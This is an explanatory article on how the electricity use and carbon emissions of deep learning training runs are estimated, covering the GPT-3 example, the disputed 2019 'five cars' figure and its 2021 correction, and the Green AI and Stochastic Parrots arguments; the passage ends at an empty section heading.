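# Energy and carbon arguments that deep learning could not keep scaling (2019–2021), and how the power limits forecast for 2030 compare

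## How are the energy use and carbon footprint of a training run worked out?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds systems out of neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose settings a computer adjusts by working through examples. It is used in image recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since about 2012 researchers have improved these systems largely by making the networks bigger and giving them more data, an approach called scaling. Scaling takes computation, which uses electricity.

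Between 2019 and 2021, several groups estimated how much electricity the largest neural networks used and how much greenhouse gas was emitted in generating it. Some asked their colleagues to change how they did research, and others concluded that progress from building larger models would soon have to stop. The largest models kept growing, and forecasters now focus on whether the supply of electrical power will limit that growth by 2030. The earlier arguments and the current forecasts rest on the same few quantities.

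### Training, chips and FLOP

A neural network's settings are called its parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion of them. A *training run* is the computation that sets the parameters from data, and a *frontier run* is one of the largest training runs of its time. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer users. A developer pays for the training run once but pays for inference each time a user asks a question.

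Both kinds of work run on *accelerators*, chips that do many simple calculations at once. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from the American company Nvidia, and Google makes its own, the TPU. The unit of work is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs. Recent frontier runs take about 10²⁶, about 300 times as many, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI.

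*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) recommended reporting a run's FLOP count because it does not depend on where or on what machine the run takes place. The electricity used varies with the hardware, and the carbon emitted varies with the local grid and even the time of day, so a FLOP count alone gives neither the electricity nor the carbon.

### Energy and power

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A heater that draws one kilowatt (kW) uses ten kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy in ten hours. A thousand kilowatts make a megawatt (MW), a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), and the units of energy scale the same way (MWh, GWh).

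Two training runs can use the same energy but draw very different amounts of power. If one run takes ten months and another does the same work in one month on ten times as many chips, their electricity bills and carbon emissions are about the same, because both depend on the energy used. But the second run needs ten times the power while it lasts, and the cables, transformers and power stations have to be big enough to supply it.

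### The formula

The usual calculation has two steps. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, wrote it in this form:

*energy in kWh = hours of training × number of chips × average watts per chip × PUE ÷ 1,000*

*emissions in kg CO2e = energy in kWh × carbon intensity*

*Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, a 2025 review, gives the same two steps, so the method has stayed in use longer than the models Patterson and colleagues applied it to.

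The watts per chip should include a share of the power used by the rest of the server that holds the accelerator. Patterson and colleagues counted a share for memory, fans, network equipment and the server's ordinary processor.

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Most of the remaining energy is used for cooling or lost in distributing the power. Patterson and colleagues report that in 2020 the average American data centre had a PUE of 1.59 and Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, had a PUE of 1.11. The same computation would therefore use about 40% more electricity in the average American data centre than in Google's.

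Carbon intensity is the mass of greenhouse gas that a grid emits for each kilowatt-hour. It is measured in CO2 equivalent (CO2e), which counts methane and other greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. Intensity varies more than any other term in the formula. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) introduced an online calculator built from public grid data, with figures for North America that ranged from 20 grams per kWh in Quebec to 736.6 grams in Iowa. An international team trained the language model BLOOM on a French supercomputer, using 433 MWh and emitting 25 tonnes of CO2e. Meta's OPT, a model of nearly equal size, used 324 MWh but emitted 70 tonnes, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the BLOOM model.

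Companies often report a second, lower figure. *Gross* emissions come from the mix of power stations on the grid, while *net* emissions subtract the clean electricity the company has bought. Under the usual accounting standard, as Patterson and colleagues explain, a company can offset a megawatt-hour used in Georgia in July with a megawatt-hour of clean energy from Montana in November. Google's stricter method credits only clean electricity bought on the same local grid for the same hour. By that method, its wind contracts lowered the Iowa data centre's carbon intensity in December 2020 from 0.478 kg per kWh gross to 0.080 kg net. Seven of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, and they concede that nobody can tell which electrons a data centre receives. A net figure accounts for the clean electricity the company bought, which doesn't change how much electricity the machines use.

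### GPT-3 worked through

Patterson and colleagues started from the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3. Each Nvidia V100 chip performed 24.6 trillion FLOP per second, so the run took about 3.55 million chip-hours, or 14.8 days on 10,000 chips. At 330 watts per chip, the servers used about 1,170 MWh, and a PUE of 1.10 brought the total to 1,287 MWh. At a carbon intensity of 0.429 kg of CO2e per kWh, the run emitted 552 tonnes of CO2e.

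The same inputs give the power. Ten thousand chips at 330 watts, multiplied by 1.10, draw a steady 3.6 MW.

According to the paper, a direct return flight between San Francisco and New York emits about 180 tonnes for the whole plane, or 1.2 tonnes per passenger. Training GPT-3 therefore emitted roughly as much as three such flights.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | OpenAI published it |
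| Speed of each chip | 24.6 trillion FLOP per second | OpenAI measured it |
| Power per chip, with its share of the server | 330 W | OpenAI measured it |
| PUE | 1.10 | OpenAI supplied it for the Microsoft data centre |
| Number of chips | 10,000 | Inferred from an Nvidia press release |
| Carbon intensity | 0.429 kg per kWh | US average, for want of the data centre's own figure |

The guess about the number of chips doesn't affect the energy or carbon figures. With 1,000 chips, the run would have taken about 21 weeks and used the same 1,287 MWh. It would have drawn only 0.36 MW, however, so the 3.6 MW figure is only as reliable as the press release. The carbon figure depends on the grid. The run would have emitted 26 tonnes at Lacoste and colleagues' carbon intensity for Quebec and 948 tonnes at their highest value for Iowa. GPT-3's gross and net emissions are identical in the paper because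 it used the US average for both, so the net figure doesn't reflect any clean power Microsoft had bought.

The energy estimate depends heavily on the chip's measured speed. A V100's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP per second, five times what it achieved when training GPT-3. Using the peak speed in the calculation would have given about 250 MWh, a fifth of the estimate from the measured speed.

Outsiders rarely have measurements like these. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) points out that most estimates are calculated from chip-hours because data on the chips' actual power use are missing. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) found both the training time and the number of chips for only 15% of the entries in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Estimates for the same model can differ widely. For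 OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), Morand and colleagues calculate 32.8 GWh, whereas the *ICT* paper cites an estimate of 7.2 GWh.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and used 310 GWh. Because gas turbines appear to have supplied most of the power, it used the carbon intensity of natural gas, 0.49 kg per kWh, and estimated emissions of about 154,000 tonnes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tonnes for the same model. Epoch AI warns that its chip-hour figure is based largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Careful estimates of a frontier run normally differ by a factor of two, and some published estimates have been wrong by far more.

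The average power draw is enough to calculate a run's energy use, but it also hides swings that a grid operator has to cope with. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) measured their GPUs' power draw more than once a second while training models at the Allen Institute for AI. The GPUs drew about 85% of their maximum power during training and about 15% whenever the system paused to save a copy of the model.

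### What the formula omits

The GPT-3 figure covers the electricity for one successful run. It excludes the smaller-scale tests of many designs that developers do beforehand, and any large runs that fail. Patterson and colleagues acknowledged this but had no records from which to calculate the extra electricity.

Several developers have since kept such records. BLOOM's final run accounted for about 37% of the project's computing emissions. At the Allen Institute, Morrison and colleagues (2025) attributed 159 tonnes of emissions to development and 312 tonnes to the final runs, so development made up a third of the combined total. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that for the institute's later Olmo 3 models, development emitted 2,757 tonnes and the final runs 647, with another 675 for generating artificial training data. The researchers attribute development's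 larger share to the extra stages that now follow the main run, each of which needs its own experiments. One such stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers.

Final training runs also seem to account for a minority of computation at commercial developers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that they took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computation for research and development in 2024. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may be higher because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. None of this gives a reliable multiplier for getting from GPT-3's final run to the whole project, because OpenAI has not published its development costs. The 552 tonnes are a lower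 bound on the project's emissions, and how much higher the true total is remains unknown.

The second omission is the emissions from making the chips, and estimates of them vary widely. Morand and colleagues find that making the hardware accounts for a median of 23% of a training run's footprint, with a range of 12% to 58%. In both Allen Institute studies, it is about 4%. Nvidia does not publish the emissions from making its GPUs, so each group has to borrow an estimate or model its own.

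The calculation also leaves out inference, which Patterson and colleagues excluded because training is easier to isolate. They noted that most companies use more energy serving a model than training it, and cited an Nvidia estimate that inference made up 80–90% of the machine-learning workload.

Counting any of these omitted items would raise the carbon total but would not change the power that the final run draws, which is the quantity forecast for 2030.

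### The trend that caused the alarm

Three return flights' worth of carbon is small compared with the emissions of almost any industry, but people in 2019 were worried about the rate of growth. Their evidence was a short analysis by OpenAI.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. The first version of the post also reported 300,000-fold growth, but it gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and a twelvefold increase under an 18-month Moore's law, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records.

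OpenAI's comparison ran from AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained in under a week on two consumer graphics cards, to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and a third of their peak speed, which was its estimate of the speed they achieved. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed to within 10%. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three for each system, which is a small error next to a 300,000-fold rise.

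Better chips explained part of the increase, but OpenAI thought most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It expected cost to limit the number of chips eventually, and physics to limit their efficiency. It also thought the trend could last several more years, because the hardware for the largest runs then cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

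Under the footprint formula, that growth was reason to worry. Ten times the computation every year takes ten times the chip-hours unless chips get faster, and chips were improving far more slowly than tenfold a year. *Green AI*, by Schwartz and colleagues, opened with the 300,000-fold rise and described its carbon footprint as surprisingly large. If computation had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown another 300,000-fold in a little over five years.

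## How large did the 2019 studies say training emissions were, and were they right?

OpenAI's 2018 analysis counted only operations. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing), by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), estimated the electricity use and emissions of several well-known language systems. Its largest figure, 626,155 pounds of CO2e (284 tonnes), became one of the most quoted numbers in the debate. That figure was far too high, though most of the paper's other estimates have held up.

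### One day of measurement, scaled up

The researchers chose four systems with freely available code. The Transformer is a 2017 translation network whose design underlies today's chatbots. ELMo and BERT learn general features of text that other programs can build on, and GPT-2 was OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3. The researchers trained each system for up to a day on a single Nvidia Titan X GPU (ELMo used three GPUs of another type) and repeatedly measured the power drawn by the GPUs, CPU and memory.

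They stopped the training before it finished and estimated emissions with the usual footprint formula. They multiplied the average power reading by the number of GPUs and the training hours that each system's developers had reported. They then multiplied by 1.58, the average PUE of the world's data centres in 2018, and by 0.954 pounds (0.433 kg) of CO2e per kWh, the US average.

| Workload | GPUs | Hours | Power (W) | Energy incl. PUE (kWh) | CO2e (lb) | CO2e (tonnes) |
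|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, small version | 8 | 12 | 1,416 | 27 | 26 | 0.01 |
| Transformer, large version | 8 | 84 | 1,515 | 201 | 192 | 0.09 |
| ELMo | 3 | 336 | 518 | 275 | 262 | 0.12 |
| BERT | 64 | 79 | 12,042 | 1,507 | 1,438 | 0.65 |
| Search for a better Transformer | 8 | 274,120 | 1,515 | 656,347 | 626,155 | 284 |

Google trained BERT on its own TPUs and had not published how much power they draw, so the BERT row describes a version that Nvidia trained on 64 of its GPUs. For GPT-2, which OpenAI had also trained on TPUs, Strubell and colleagues gave a cost of $12,902 to $43,008 for rented computing but left the carbon cell blank.

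Apart from the search, these are small amounts. BERT's 1,438 pounds is less than the 1,984 pounds that the researchers counted for one passenger flying between New York and San Francisco. If anything, the figures for ordinary runs are too low. Patterson and colleagues at Google later measured the large Transformer on the same type of GPU that its developers had used and got 296 watts per chip, against 189 in the 2019 study. That raises the energy for the same run from 201 to 316 kWh. Google's measurement included everything in the rack, including network switches and power supplies. The Google team also suspected that Nvidia's measuring tool, which they said took a reading only once a minute, had missed some of the power draw.

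### What a whole project used

Strubell and colleagues also went through the logs of one of their own projects, a program for analysing the grammar of sentences. The paper describing it won a best-paper prize in 2018. Over 172 days they had launched 4,789 training jobs in 123 searches for good *hyperparameters*, the settings chosen before training starts, such as the size of the network. The shortest job crashed after three minutes and the longest ran for nine days. Together the jobs took 239,942 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running nonstop for six months.

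Training the program once took 120 GPU-hours and about $5 of electricity. The whole project used $9,870 of electricity, about 3% to 10% of the $103,000 to $350,000 it would have cost on rented cloud machines. Its emissions were 78,468 pounds (36 tonnes), about 2,000 times those of a single run and a little more than two average Americans emit in a year. This estimate comes from complete records, and the later dispute with Google did not affect it.

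### How the 626,155 pounds came about

The last row of the table describes a *neural architecture search*, in which a program automatically tries many network designs to find a better one. David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang at Google had run such a search to improve on the Transformer, and called the result the Evolved Transformer. Their program tried about 15,000 designs, dropping most of them early, and performed 979 million training steps in total. Each step is one round of adjusting a network's parameters.

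Strubell and colleagues turned those steps into carbon as follows:

- The large Transformer had taken 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The search had 3,263 times as many steps, which at that speed would take 274,120 hours, or 31 years, on one eight-GPU machine.
- The machine drew 1,515 watts, so it would use 415,410 kWh.
- Multiplying by the PUE of 1.58 gives 656,347 kWh for the whole data centre.
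- At 0.954 pounds per kWh, that emits 626,155 pounds.

For comparison they listed the lifetime emissions of an average car, fuel included, as 126,000 pounds. The search came to 4.97 cars.

### From a search to "five cars"

The comparison appeared in a table on the paper's first page, and the layout was easy to misread. The table listed the search under the large Transformer, in a block headed "Training one model (GPU)". According to *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, one of the 2019 authors posted the table on Twitter, many people shared it, and the press picked it up. MIT Technology Review (2019) ran a headline that attributed the emissions of five cars to "a single AI model". Further down, its reporter explained that the figure came from an architecture search and that BERT, the highest-emitting model without one, had emitted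 about 1,400 pounds.

The figure spread more widely than the explanation behind it. In 2020 MIT's *Shrinking Deep Learning's Carbon Footprint* attributed the 626,000 pounds to "training a large deep-learning model" and did not mention a search. When Luccioni and colleagues sampled 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use in April 2025, 9% still repeated the claim that training a language model emits as much as five cars. Luccioni has also described people applying the number to small statistical models run on a laptop, including those climate researchers used to detect deforestation.

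Academic authors made the same mistake. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues at Google named two papers that had confused the search that produced the Evolved Transformer with a single training run of the model. One was *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which forecast an end to scaling. Readers of those papers would have believed that one training run took more than two million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars. According to the Google team, it took 120 hours on TPUs, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kg of CO2e, about 120,000 times less than the emissions estimated for the search. The 2.4 kg figure is flattering because it includes a credit for Google's wind contracts in Iowa. Without that credit, the run emits 14 kg, about 20,000 times less than the search estimate.

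### The 2021 correction

The 284 tonnes was also wrong as an estimate of the search. Patterson and colleagues, who included So, Le and Liang, recalculated it in 2021. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that every step of the search took as much computing as a step in training the large Transformer. But So's team had compared the designs on a small *proxy task* and scaled up only the best. The proxy used the small Transformer, which needs 2.3 times less computing time per step. It also processed an eighth as much text in each step. Together, these differences reduced the computing per step by a factor of 18.7.

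With that change, and the same GPUs, average data centre and average US grid as in 2019, the search emits 15.2 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues present this as the figure for an average organisation. They calculated 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original estimate, for Google's actual run, which used 200 of its own TPU v2 chips at a data centre in Georgia with a PUE of 1.10.

| Version of the search | Chip-hours | Watts per chip | PUE | CO2e per kWh | Tonnes of CO2e |
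|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues' estimate | 2,193,000 (P100) | 189 | 1.58 | 0.433 kg | 284 |
| Same, with the small proxy task | 117,500 (P100) | 189 | 1.58 | 0.433 kg | 15.2 |
| As Google ran it | 32,600 (TPU v2) | 208 | 1.10 | 0.431 kg | 3.2 |

Most of the drop from 15.2 to 3.2 tonnes comes from the chips. The TPUs needed 3.6 times fewer hours but drew slightly more power, so they used about 3.3 times less energy. The more efficient data centre cut emissions by a further factor of 1.4. Georgia's electricity that month was about as carbon-intensive as the US average, so the grid did not contribute to the drop. The estimate for the search falls from five car lifetimes of emissions to about a quarter of one for an average organisation and an eighteenth of one for Google.

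The 2019 paper's own figures suggested that its GPU estimate was too high. Strubell and colleagues had also estimated how long the search took on TPUs, using a training speed that So's team had published. They got 32,623 hours, almost exactly what Google later reported. Their GPU estimate was 67 times as many chip-hours, yet a TPU v2 runs a Transformer only four or five times as fast as a P100. They used the TPU estimate when they criticised the search for spending about $150,000 on a gain of 0.1 points in translation quality, but they lacked the TPU's power draw. Multiplying their TPU hours by the 208 watts that Google measured, and keeping their assumption of an average data centre and grid, gives 4.6 tonnes.

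### Why the cost of a search is shared

Developers only have to run the search once for a given kind of problem and range of designs, and anyone can then train the winning design. Patterson and colleagues compare the search to the computer simulations used to design an LED bulb, which nobody would add to the footprint of every bulb sold. Google published the Evolved Transformer's code, and the design matches the large Transformer's translation quality with 25% less energy.

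Their main example is Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Training it in December 2019 emitted 96 tonnes. They calculate that it would have emitted another 48.5 tonnes without the Evolved Transformer, 15 times the 3.2 tonnes emitted by the search that found it.

The saving is an estimate, because Google did not also train Meena on the ordinary Transformer. It depends on how much more energy that run would have needed. If the design saved 25%, as it did in translation, the saving would be about 32 tonnes and the ratio 10 to 1. An organisation with average equipment, whose search had emitted 15.2 tonnes, would still have saved more than that after one such run. At the original 284 tonnes it would have taken about six. The general argument therefore still holds with less favourable numbers, but only for designs that people go on to use. In 2022 Patterson and colleagues put the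 break-even point at "more than a few" training runs of the discovered model.

### How far to trust the correction

Anyone can check the factor of 18.7 using the description of the proxy task in So's paper and the Transformer's published training times, although Patterson and colleagues concede that the details were scattered across several subsections. The remaining factor of about five depends on power readings and data-centre records that only Google had.

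The average-organisation case uses the 2019 reading of 189 watts per P100, but Google's own readings of that chip averaged 271 watts. The lower figure favours Google's side of the argument. At 271 watts, the search would have emitted about 22 tonnes, and the 2019 estimate would have been about 13 times too high.

Google also had a reason to want the number corrected. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left the company in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. The paper's section on environmental costs relied on the 2019 study, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. The correction appeared four months after she left, with Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, among its authors. The dispute doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it is relevant to which errors Google chose to pursue.

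On a podcast by Bender and Hanna (2023), *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*, Strubell accepted that the estimate was wrong for this one search. Strubell said the researchers had stated which hardware and grid they assumed, and had left the TPU cells blank because Google had disclosed too little. When the Google team asked for comments on an early draft, Strubell had also urged them to publish their actual numbers. In an undated Twitter thread, Strubell called Google's estimates "technically more correct" and attributed this mainly to proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of the data centres.

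That defence explains only part of the gap. Google's secrecy mattered, because a published power figure for the TPU would have led to nearly the right answer. But the carbon intensity made no difference, and the proxy-task error inflates the estimate for any data centre, including the average American one the researchers specified. Luccioni and colleagues' 2025 account, which Strubell co-wrote, repeats the 284-tonne estimate and its assumptions but doesn't mention the proxy task.

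Strubell's objection that one mistaken estimate reveals little about training in general is stronger, and the 2021 paper itself supports it. The paper credits Strubell with suggesting the addition of data on five recent large models, one of which, GPT-3, is listed at 552 tonnes. That is 1.94 times the disputed figure and close to ten car lifetimes, for one ordinary training run with no architecture search. The two Google models in the table that date from 2019 are lower, with T5 at 47 tonnes and Meena at 96.

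The largest later models have emitted far more. Luccioni and colleagues cite Meta's own figure of 8,930 tonnes for the largest Llama 3.1 model, about 31 times the 284 tonnes, and the estimates for Grok 4 are hundreds of times the 284 tonnes. The five-cars claim was false for every model that Strubell and colleagues listed, but within about a year it was too low for the largest training runs. Small models still emit far less, and Luccioni and colleagues list one from the Allen Institute that emitted 0.3 tonnes.

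### Calculators and trackers

An outsider who misreads how a training run worked can get its emissions wrong by a factor of 19, apart from any errors about the chips or the grid. Several groups built tools that let developers estimate their own footprints instead. The online calculator from Lacoste and colleagues, which appeared a few months after Strubell's study, takes the GPU type, training hours and server location as inputs. It looks up the rest, assuming that each server runs on the local grid.

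Lacoste and colleagues called the result an approximation with a large margin of error. They pointed out that a developer could cut direct emissions by a factor of 40 by moving from a fossil-fuel grid to a renewable one. They added that the worldwide gain would be much smaller if everybody did this, because the clean sites would fill up and other work would have to run elsewhere.

Other tools measure energy use while the computation runs. In 2020 Peter Henderson and colleagues released *experiment-impact-tracker*, which records energy use and emissions, including those of preliminary runs. They also published a ranking to encourage competition on efficiency. Carbontracker, from the same year, measures energy use at the start of a run and predicts the total, so a developer can stop a run whose predicted footprint is too high. Lacoste's co-authors later helped build CodeCarbon, which logs emissions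 automatically.

Patterson and colleagues compared two calculators with their own figures, mostly based on measured power, for the models in their paper. Lacoste and colleagues' tool gave between 0.53 and 1.64 times Patterson's figures for gross emissions, and averaged 8% low. Green Algorithms, a similar website, gave between 0.91 and 2.42 times those figures, and averaged 48% high. The published Green Algorithms estimate for Meena was 164 tonnes, but the website later gave 85, compared with 96 in Google's accounts. Neither calculator estimates net emissions.

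A calculator gets within a factor of two when its user knows which chips ran and for how long, and that is accurate enough for most purposes. It would not have prevented the mistake about the Evolved Transformer, because the number of hours was wrong.

### What Strubell and colleagues asked for

Strubell and colleagues ended by asking researchers in their field to report how long a model takes to train and how much its accuracy depends on hyperparameters, so that others could judge how much computing it would need before adopting it. They wanted a measure of training time that did not depend on the hardware, such as the number of operations needed.

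They also wanted academic researchers to have fairer access to computers. They noted that companies had built most of the models in the study, and feared that researchers without money would have to drop good ideas. They proposed a shared, government-funded computing centre. They calculated that buying the machines for their own grammar project would have cost $145,000, about half the top price for renting them in the cloud.

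Finally, they asked industry and universities to work on more efficient chips and algorithms. Researchers commonly tuned hyperparameters by grid search, which means training a model for every combination of settings. The authors suggested the easy change of trying combinations at random or using earlier results to choose the next one. Software for this already existed, but few NLP researchers used it. The authors thought this was because it worked poorly with the popular deep learning programs.

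These estimates were not forecasts that progress would stop. Every figure in Strubell and colleagues' paper concerns work already done, and they did not project how training runs would grow. They argued that the energy had better uses, such as heating a family's home, and that the expense shut people out of research. Patterson and colleagues disputed the 284-tonne estimate but endorsed the call to publish training times and chip counts, and agreed that conferences should judge expensive models on efficiency as well as accuracy.

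## What did Green AI ask for, and did anyone act on it?

Strubell and colleagues had asked researchers to report what their models cost to train. In July 2019, Schwartz and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle extended that request from language processing to all of deep learning. Their position paper, *Green AI*, argued that researchers should judge AI work on efficiency as well as accuracy, and publish a "price tag" for developing, training and running each model.

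### Red AI and its cost

Schwartz and colleagues used *Red AI* for research that improves accuracy through massive computation, which they described as buying stronger results. They used *Green AI* for research that reaches new results without using more computation, and ideally by using less. They blamed the growth of Red AI on the field's pursuit of "state-of-the-art" results. Public leaderboards ranked systems by accuracy and usually left out how much computation they used, so a team that used a hundred times as much for a small gain still ranked higher.

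They summed up the cost of a result in one relation:

*Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H*

The computation needed to produce a result R is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments, meaning how many times the team trains the model while looking for good settings.

Suppose a team builds a small translation model. Processing one sentence takes 10 billion FLOP, the training set has 100 million sentences, and the team runs 20 experiments, for a total of 10¹⁰ × 10⁸ × 20 = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The next year the team uses a larger model that needs twice as many FLOP per sentence, trains on ten times as many sentences and runs five times as many experiments. The total rises by a factor of 2 × 10 × 5 = 100, to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the team then reports only the FLOP for its best run, the published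 figure is 2 × 10¹⁹, or 1% of what the team used.

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged that the relation is a simplification. Different settings can change how much computation each example takes, and the formula leaves out how many times training passes through the dataset.

They gave recent examples of growth in each factor:

- **Cost per example:** Google's BERT-large had about 350 million parameters. Within a year OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Allen Institute's own Grover had 1.5 billion each, and training Grover took 256 TPU chips for two weeks at an estimated cost of $25,000.
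- **Size of the dataset:** BERT-large learned from 3 billion word fragments. XLNet, which soon outperformed it, learned from 32 billion.
- **Number of experiments:** Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks in one architecture search. At DeepMind, another team tried 1,500 combinations of settings for a single fixed design.

In each case accuracy rose much more slowly than the amount of computation. Schwartz and colleagues cited evidence that accuracy grows at best logarithmically with the size of the model or dataset, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying that size by at least the same factor. The image-recognition network ResNeXt used almost 35% more operations than its predecessor, ResNet, and was half a percentage point more accurate.

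To gauge how much researchers cared about efficiency, "Green AI" sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences, ACL (language processing), NeurIPS (machine learning in general) and CVPR (computer vision), and recorded the main contribution each paper claimed. Accuracy was a target in 90% of the ACL papers, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 75% of the CVPR papers. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers claimed a new efficiency result. The share at NeurIPS was 55% because many of its papers included mathematical bounds on how quickly a method learns, which "Green AI" counted as a kind of efficiency.

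Sixty papers is a small sample, and it measures what researchers claimed credit for, not how much computation they used. A paper about accuracy can require little computation. The sample does support the narrower point that researchers had less to gain professionally from making a model more efficient than from making one more accurate.

### Why count operations?

Schwartz and colleagues compared five possible measures of efficiency, looking for one that would give the same result in different laboratories, in different years and on different machines.

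| Measure | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | It is the quantity people want to reduce | It depends on the local grid and the time of day |
| Electricity | It doesn't depend on the grid, and GPUs often report it | It depends on the hardware |
| Running time | A faster model does less work, other things being equal | It depends on the hardware and on what else the machine is doing |
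| Number of parameters | It doesn't depend on the hardware, and it tracks memory use | Models of the same size can do very different amounts of work |
| FLOP | It counts the work itself, on any machine | It leaves out memory, and it depends on how well the code is written |

"Green AI" recommended measuring efficiency by the number of floating-point operations a model performs. The count assigns a fixed cost to one addition and one multiplication, then breaks every larger operation down into those two. It can differ sharply from the number of parameters. For example, AlexNet has more parameters than ResNet but needs far fewer operations to process an image.

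Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged several limits of counting operations. The count leaves out the extra energy and money that a model can require when it needs a lot of memory. Two programs for the same model can perform very different amounts of work, and the researchers thought the field should start giving credit for good implementations. At the time, no software package could count the operations in every modern design.

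"Green AI" also argued that the number of floating-point operations is tied to energy use because it measures the work a machine does. The link is loose because energy use also depends on how close the chips come to their peak speed, and GPT-3's chips fell far short of theirs.

Green AI's other proposals were mostly about how the field gives credit. It asked conferences to tell reviewers to value efficiency as a contribution, even in a paper that doesn't improve on the best accuracy. It asked researchers to publish how accuracy changes with the computing budget and the amount of training data, so that others can see what accuracy a smaller budget would give. It also asked organisations to keep releasing trained models so that others don't have to train their own. Green AI questioned whether buying carbon credits was as good as using less energy.

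### What they expected from larger models

*Green AI* neither set nor predicted a limit on the size of training runs. Schwartz and colleagues called Red AI valuable and wrote that heavy spending still improved performance, though at a falling rate. They left open whether the gains would eventually stop. They presented Green AI as an option for researchers, "not an exclusive mandate", and wanted an undergraduate with a laptop to be able to write a paper that a leading conference would accept.

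Green AI made one prediction, that the financial and environmental cost of ever larger models would not fall soon, because model size was growing much faster than performance. Continuing to improve AI simply by making models larger would take more and more resources. The growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 fits that prediction. Other researchers went further and forecast from the same diminishing returns that scaling would have to stop.

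### Who benefits and who is harmed

Schwartz and colleagues worried mainly about researchers who could not afford to take part. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) considered the effects on people outside the field. They examined the risks of ever larger language models, including bias in the training text and the ease of producing convincing falsehoods. The paper was at the centre of Gebru's departure from Google. Its environmental argument takes up one short section.

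"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that language technology first benefits people who already have the most advantages, such as those who can afford an Alexa speaker or an Apple device with Siri and who speak a variety of language the technology can handle. Climate change harms the world's most marginalised communities first. The paper asked whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives, which is likely to be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to bear the environmental harm of large English models when nobody was building models of similar scale for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

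They argued that clean electricity would not solve the problem because most cloud providers' energy did not come from renewable sources, renewable power has environmental costs of its own, and a data centre that buys it leaves less for other uses.

Bender and colleagues compared the average person's emissions of about 5 tonnes a year with the 284 tonnes that Strubell and colleagues had estimated for the architecture search. That estimate was far too high, but GPT-3's 552 tonnes equals the annual emissions of about 110 people. The comparison holds for the kind of model they were writing about, although they used the wrong example.

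The 552 tonnes may be too little to measurably harm anyone in the Maldives, but the same is true of almost any single source of emissions, so that argument would excuse nearly all of them. The claim about who benefits holds up less well now. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites a Microsoft estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years, a much wider public than the owners of smart speakers in 2021. The estimate doesn't show how many of those users live in the places most exposed to climate change, or how well the models work in their languages.

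Bender and colleagues advised researchers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost of a project before starting it, to report the energy they used, and to judge models partly by the resources they consume. They suggested that for a model with many users, one that takes fewer resources to run may be the better choice even if it takes more to train. They also recommended a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why, while it can still choose an alternative.

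They went further than Schwartz and colleagues by urging the field to move away from ever larger models. This was also advice, not a forecast. They expected models to keep growing for as long as larger ones performed better.

### What researchers adopted

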